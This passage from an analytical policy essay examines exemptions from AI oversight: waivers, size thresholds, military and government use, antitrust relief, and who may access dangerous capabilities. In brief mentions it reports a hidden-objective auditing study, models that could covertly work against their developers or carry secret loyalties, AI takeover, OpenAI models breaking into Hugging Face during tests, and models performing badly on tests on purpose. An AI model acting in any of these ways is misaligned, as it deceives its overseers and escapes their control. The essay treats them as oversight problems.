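|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | Ideally the public, or else many people, including auditors and legislators from all parties |
| Hacking | Those who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

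Their advice on hacking supports a programme like Project Glasswing, but they say several parties should watch the defenders in case one of them finds a flaw and secretly exploits it. They also recommend against a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, since nobody outside would have the expertise to check it. That is a serious objection to the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed.

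In a 2025 auditing experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access that can include training data and source code. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That work is related to secret loyalties, but a model that secretly served OpenAI's chief executive would be a different case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. For instance, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages,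 according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Employees may notice things that auditors miss. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* supports a bill that would protect employees who report AI dangers. An employee who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days, so a hostile administration, including one run by someone seeking power, could not delay it forever.

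### Objections to the coup argument

An obvious criticism is that this scenario requires too many things to happen. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. Those numbers are invented, and a coup could happen in other ways, so the true probability might be higher or much lower. Even a 3% chance of losing democratic government would justify considerable precautions.

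Another criticism is that no developer will get far enough ahead. Davidson and colleagues themselves report that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy developers can often catch up within a year or two. They reply that this could change once AI fully automates AI research. Davidson forecasts a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the four months after that, though nobody can test this yet.

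A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this but expect many such leaders to be opportunists, who would not attempt a coup unless they already had the means. That seems plausible for an executive who has to persuade colleagues to switch off monitoring, but less so for a president who controls the agencies that enforce the rules.

Some people worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup would make such a takeover more likely, because the plotter would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If so, some safeguards would reduce both risks.

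### Howard's case for open access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, warned about concentrated power two years before Davidson and colleagues did, but drew a different conclusion. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on safe models would force developers to keep the full models to themselves and sell the public a limited service. The few with full access would become much more powerful than everyone else. Ambitious people would then try to join them or steal the models, so the restrictions might not even stop misuse. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI and support open-source models, so that many more people could work on defences.

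The split between Fable and Mythos resembles the limited service he described, although Anthropic chose it without a licensing law. The rest of his prediction is still hypothetical, and some of his evidence is dated. For example, he cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043 as a reason not to hurry.

He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. This doesn't strictly refute him, since testing is a kind of use, but it shows that rules that apply only when a product reaches customers can take effect too late. His argument for having many defenders is also stronger for software, where a fix can spread in days, than for biology, where a new vaccine takes months and one attacker may be enough to cause harm.

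Open models would not make everyone equally powerful, because people need chips to run them. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, a company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000 copies, and a university with 80 can run ten. Open access would still let the university study the model and build on it without anyone's permission.

Davidson and colleagues share Howard's fear of exclusive access, but they would give the most dangerous abilities to several supervised groups rather than to everyone. This works only if the groups are independent enough to oppose one another. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners need one company's approval, and one government could order their access cut off, so they are a weak check on that company or that government.

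## How can exemptions for AI be designed or avoided?

Legislators usually grant an exemption to address a real difficulty. A small company may be unable to pay for a yearly audit, and an army can't publish the weaknesses of its targeting system. Legislators can often solve the difficulty by changing the duty instead of removing it, although every alternative has drawbacks. When they do grant an exemption, its terms largely determine how much oversight is left.

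### Alternatives to an exemption

Small developers could have lighter duties instead of none. The FRONTIER Act scales duties this way, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes, but only above its computing threshold. Suppose a developer below the threshold had to register, keep its test results and report serious accidents, and this took 40 hours a year at $100 an hour. The $4,000 cost would be 0.2% of a $2 million budget, whereas a $500,000 audit would be a quarter of it. But the government would have to track many more companies, most of which would never report anything important.

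Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go much further, requiring every AI company to obtain a public charter and have it reapproved every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This avoids a size exemption, but a charter is a heavy burden for a start-up, and the proposal does not define "AI company". Votes in Congress on individual companies would also encourage the contest for special treatment that Buchanan and Congleton warned about.

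A flexible standard can adjust to a company's size without setting a threshold. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A reasonable step for a company with 20 employees could be much smaller than for one with 5,000. The drawback is uncertainty. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), and a small company without good lawyers might do too much or too little.

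Legislators could also base duties on what a model can do. Dario Amodei has suggested that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain success rate should have to pass safety checks before its developer continues, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). A rule like this would cover a company with no revenue or a developer that publishes its weights if its model met the threshold.

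But somebody has to test the models, and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 40 models need testing and four of them are dangerous. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it will flag 3.6 of each on average. Half the flagged models would then be harmless, and their developers would have extra duties for no reason. The test would also have about a one in three chance of missing at least one dangerous model. Developers would have a reason to make a model perform badly on the test, too. A sensible compromise is a low computing threshold that determines which models need testing, with further duties depending on the results. The law would also have to cover small models trained on the answers of large ones.

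If secrecy is the reason for seeking an exemption, the duty can stay in place and inspectors with security clearances can check compliance in private. The Y-12 weapons plant came under the hazardous waste law in 1984 and remained secret. S. 5601, a Senate bill from September 2026, would apply a similar idea to AI suppliers. They would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would have to inform the armed services committees within another seven days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Confidential oversight is much better than none, but it is weaker than public oversight because clearances take time, every additional reader could leak a secret, and the public has to trust people who can't explain what they saw.

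Developers who use a model internally could have duties from the day their staff begin to rely on it. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Holland & Knight note that he compared them to supervisors stationed inside large banks. Their access would expose trade secrets to more people, and formal approval of every internal version could seriously slow research. If a review takes 30 days and a developer produces a new version every two weeks, the reviewers will never catch up. They could instead review a family of versions together and repeat the review only after a large change. However, bank supervisors had access to Silicon Valley Bank and did not prevent its failure. Evaluators who find a problem need someone who can order the company to stop.

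### Tests for an exemption that remains

Some exemptions will still make sense. For instance, a military unit under attack can't wait for an auditor. The cases in banking, weapons production, aviation and treaties suggest seven tests for such an exemption.

| Test | What to ask | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Which specific problem does the exemption solve? | The Pentagon stretched an aviation exemption for "sensitive" flights to cover training |
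| Outside decider | Does someone other than the beneficiary grant it? | The Atomic Energy Commission wrote and checked the safety rules for its own weapons plants |
| End date | Does it end unless somebody renews it? | Exemptions for methyl bromide shrank when governments had to reapply every year |
| Notice | Will a legislature or the public hear of it? | The public learned of waivers for dozens of oil refineries only through a leak |
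| Record | Can an investigator later find out what happened and why? | The US border agency deleted a tool's earlier entries on risk when it reclassified the tool |
| Independent review | Can a court or auditor examine it? | A federal judge rejected the claim that Y-12 was outside the waste law |
| Substitute safeguard | What protects the same people in the meantime? | Controllers could still follow the Army's helicopter on radar |

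Nobody has measured how much each test helps. The outside decider and the end date are probably the most important, because together they make the beneficiary apply again to someone who can refuse. The record takes little effort to keep and makes most of the other tests possible. A minor exemption doesn't need to meet all seven tests. If a regulator excuses a university from filing a form, a public list of such decisions is probably enough.

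An end date limits an exemption only if the exempt activity also ends. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree to renew it. Intelligence agencies were still expected to continue the surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). An AI waiver with an end date could have the same weakness if it let an agency finish any contract already in progress.

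The tests are easiest to apply to waivers, but they also help with exemptions written into law. The EU AI Act's national security exclusion, for example, has a stated purpose and leaves some room for review by human rights courts, but it fails the tests that call for an outside decider, an end date, notice and a record. The most useful addition to a size threshold is a regular check that exempt companies are still below it, since Silicon Valley Bank quickly outgrew its exemption.

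### Redrafting the Homeland Security waiver

Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any rule in the department's AI directive, including the prohibitions, but must write down the reasons. This waiver clause therefore meets part of the record test.

The simplest improvement would be to delete the power to waive prohibitions. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the uses that the January 2025 version prohibited, including improper profiling by race or religion and giving data to outsiders who will use it illegally. It is hard to think of a good reason to waive these prohibitions. If the department found a prohibition too broad, it could amend the directive, and everyone could read the change. This would take longer than a waiver, and the department could no longer make an exception quietly in an emergency.

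The rule against relying solely on AI to refuse government benefits is a better candidate for a waiver. Suppose that in one week after a hurricane, an AI system marks 20,000 applications for disaster aid as duplicates or fraud. If a human check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. Without a waiver, honest applicants might also wait longer for their money.

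A redrafted clause could allow this waiver and still pass the seven tests:

| Test | New wording | Cost to the department |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "The chief AI officer may waive one named requirement for one named use, to prevent serious harm that no permitted method can prevent. No waiver may permit improper surveillance or profiling." | A separate request for each use, and no waivers for convenience |
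| Outside decider | "The office that wants the waiver must ask in writing. The privacy and civil rights officers must agree. A waiver of a prohibition also needs the written agreement of the Office of Management and Budget." | Delay, and some refusals |
| End date | "A waiver ends after 90 days. Renewal requires a new request with evidence of results." | Repeated paperwork, and less certainty for contractors |
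| Notice | "The department must inform the responsible committees of Congress within seven days and the public within 30, omitting only classified details." | Political criticism, and some risk of revealing methods |
| Record | "The department must keep the request, any objections and a log of each use for ten years, even if it reclassifies the system." | Storage, and evidence that people can use in lawsuits |
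| Independent review | "The inspector general may examine every waiver and its log at any time." | Staff time, and possibly embarrassing findings |
| Substitute safeguard | "Each waiver must name a measure that protects the same people. The waiver ends if the department stops applying that measure." | The cost of the measure |

The same department already applies some of these tests to other agencies. According to ExecutiveGov, a request for an exception to its order against DeepSeek's products must name the specific provision and product, and the secretary reviews the whole order every year. The cybersecurity agency that decides on these requests is part of Homeland Security, so a request from the Department of Energy gets an outside decision, but one from the border agency does not. The redraft therefore brings in the Office of Management and Budget, which also answers to the president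 but would not benefit directly from the waiver.

In the hurricane example, the substitute safeguard could be a human decision for anyone who asks, plus a check of 400 randomly chosen refusals. If 1,000 people ask, this would take about 350 hours of work instead of 5,000. If 10% of the sampled refusals are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 people. The waiver should therefore set an error rate above which human checks resume for everyone.

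Getting three offices to agree would be too slow in some emergencies. The clause could let the chief AI officer act alone for 72 hours, after which the waiver would end unless the other two offices had agreed to it. The civil rights review may be the most expensive change, because the department cut most of its civil rights office's staff in 2025.

A more basic limitation of a redraft is that a future secretary could restore the old clause in a day, because the directive is the department's own policy. Only Congress could make the tests durable, by writing them into law.

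### Proposals for government use of AI

During the Biden administration, Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* argued that security agencies should meet the same baseline standards as other agencies, with only narrow and public modifications. It also called for an independent body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and its examples support the need for one. In 2017, for instance, Homeland Security's inspector general criticised five pilot programmes that monitored social media because the department had not measured whether they worked.

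The president's removal of privacy board members in 2025 showed the main weakness of this model. A new body would be safer as part of Congress, like its auditor, GAO. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. But like GAO, the new body could only make recommendations, so it would need a committee willing to act on them.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would give Congress a veto over some government uses of AI. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and ban AI in those areas by default. To use a particular system, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and a list of who could operate it. Congress would approve the system by ordinary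 legislation, possibly with an end date. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal penalties, and so could suppliers who helped them.

Under the current rules, an agency can usually proceed unless Congress stops it, but under this proposal it would have to wait for Congress to agree.

LawAI accepts that a divided Congress might struggle to judge complicated systems, and it recommends a new research office with secure computers and staff who have security clearances. The office could supply expertise, but it could not make the two parties cooperate, so a useful system for finding kidnapped children might wait years for a vote. If the president's party controlled both chambers, Congress might approve a dangerous system quickly.

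The proposal has its own exemptions. It would allow testing without approval, which seems necessary, though OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It also suggests preapproving "narrow" AI systems because they are unlikely to replace large numbers of officials. Facial recognition is narrow in this sense, but Just Security counted six reported cases in which police use of it led to the wrongful arrest of a Black person. Preapproving narrow AI could therefore exempt some systems that have already harmed people.

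The annual defence bill may be the most realistic way to limit military AI soon, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, October 2026) called for strong limits in the fiscal 2027 bill. S. 5601 is one candidate for inclusion, since the Senate committee that received it also writes the Senate's version of the defence bill. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million if they, or the developer of a model they use, had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. This avoids a revenue test. But S. 5601 would mainly protect models from spies and thieves, and it would put few limits on how the Pentagon uses them.

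The defence bill also gives opponents a late chance to remove a provision. In 2025 the AI chipmaker Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that removed a measure on chip exports. A year later Nvidia had lost much of its goodwill in Washington, and congressional leaders agreed to include three export measures in the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 4 December 2026 negotiators had still not released the final text, so it was unclear whether it would include any limits on military AI.

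O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a technical safeguard in which developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, as a soldier or civil servant should. This could protect people even when no overseer was watching. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. The proceedings also include a warning about "perfect enforcement", in which machines apply every law without human leniency.

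Designing AI systems to follow the law provides little protection against exemptions, because an exemption makes the conduct lawful. If an official validly waives a ban on some kind of surveillance, an AI system constrained only by the law has no reason to refuse to help with it. LawAI concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Current American policy may also discourage law-following systems. The Pentagon treated the possibility that Claude would refuse tasks as a supply chain risk, although it might object less to a model that refused only illegal tasks.

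### Antitrust relief for joint safety work

In September 2026 some AI companies sought an exemption from antitrust law to improve safety. Antitrust law limits how far competing developers can coordinate their precautions, though it is not itself a safety obligation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply to produce less, as illegal without considering any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. According to Holland & Knight, an agreement among AI companies to slow development could be treated as illegal regardless of its benefits.

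The companies differed in what they asked for. Amodei wrote that some useful coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies were asking Congress and regulators in October for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

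A joint slowdown can be profitable even if nobody does any safety work. Suppose four companies each earn $1 billion a month and would have to cut prices by a fifth once the next generation of models is released. If they all delay the release for six months, each keeps an extra $1.2 billion, and their customers pay $4.8 billion more in total. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies had delayed for safety or for profit, and the companies might have both motives. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports a similar worry among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms, who fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

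Officials from both parties have doubted that an exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the government faced a similar question over computer security. It said in a 2014 statement that companies could generally share technical information about attacks, as long as they didn't exchange prices, costs or business plans. A similar statement could cover model flaws and accident reports, but it probably wouldn't cover an agreement on when to release models.

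The companies' fear of lawsuits is reasonable, though. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Official guidance can persuade a judge but can't stop a private lawsuit. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took public comments on new ones until April 2026.

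A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information, on subjects such as loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This nearly meets the test of a stated purpose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relayed a report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, suggests that its inclusion was less certain.

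If companies do need antitrust protection for a joint delay, the Defense Production Act offers a model. It allows competitors to cooperate in a national emergency, and the government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The attorney general must find that no arrangement that restricts competition less would work, officials supervise the meetings, and each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. Five years is probably too long for AI, and an outside evaluator should confirm that the companies use the delay for safety work.

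Congress could also avoid the antitrust exemption by requiring every developer to pause at a certain capability, since companies that obey such a law are not conspiring with one another. The law would cover developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and companies can lobby for it together without an exemption. But Congress may take years to pass it, while companies could start sharing information about a dangerous flaw today.

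### How Congress ended its own exemptions

An exempt group with influence can block reform, as the Pentagon helped to do with the ROTOR Act. More encouragingly, the US Congress gave up some of its own exemptions. For decades it had exempted itself, wholly or partly, from laws on matters such as overtime pay, workplace safety and discrimination. In January 1995 it passed the Congressional Accountability Act, which applied eleven of these laws to its own offices. The Senate approved it by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 390 to 0.

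There was a serious constitutional argument for the exemption. Labour inspectors work for the executive branch, so a president could use them to harass legislators who opposed him. The Act kept the duty but created an independent office within the legislative branch to handle complaints and inspect buildings. It also let employees take many kinds of claims to court. Legislators could then no longer use the separation of powers to defend the whole exemption.

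Control of the House also changed. Republicans won it in 1994 for the first time in forty years, after making the reform the first promise in their campaign manifesto, the Contract with America. The new majority included 73 first-term Republicans, who had not spent years running exempt offices. Support was already broad before the election. In August 1994, the Democratic-controlled House had passed a similar bill by 427 votes to 4, but the Senate had not passed it. The election therefore probably explains the reform's timing better than its level of support.

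Members of Congress also had little to lose by giving up the exemption. Complying with employment law was a nuisance, but defending the exemption might have lost them their seats, because voters could immediately understand the complaint and vote out the people who benefited.

AI exemptions meet only some of these conditions. The public broadly favours regulation. In one 2026 survey, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and they may never learn about a classified waiver. The Pentagon and the largest developers also have far more at stake than a congressional office that has to pay overtime. Reform may be easier for narrow exemptions that are simple to explain, such as an official's power to waive a ban on mass surveillance.

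Congress also kept parts of its special treatment. The 1995 law ended most of the exemption, but it made employees go through confidential counselling and mediation before they could sue, which kept complaints largely hidden. In 2017 the public learned that the Treasury had paid about $17 million for 264 workplace settlements and awards over two decades. The resulting scandal led Congress to remove the compulsory counselling and mediation in 2018 and make members personally repay the government for some harassment settlements.

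A lesser-known part of the 1995 law would be easy to copy for AI. When a committee reports a bill on employment or on access to public services, it must explain how the bill applies to Congress or give reasons why it doesn't. The sanction is weak, because a majority of the chamber can vote to overlook a missing explanation. But a similar requirement for AI bills would add only a few pages to a committee's report, and legislators would have to explain publicly why they were exempting an army, an agency or a company.
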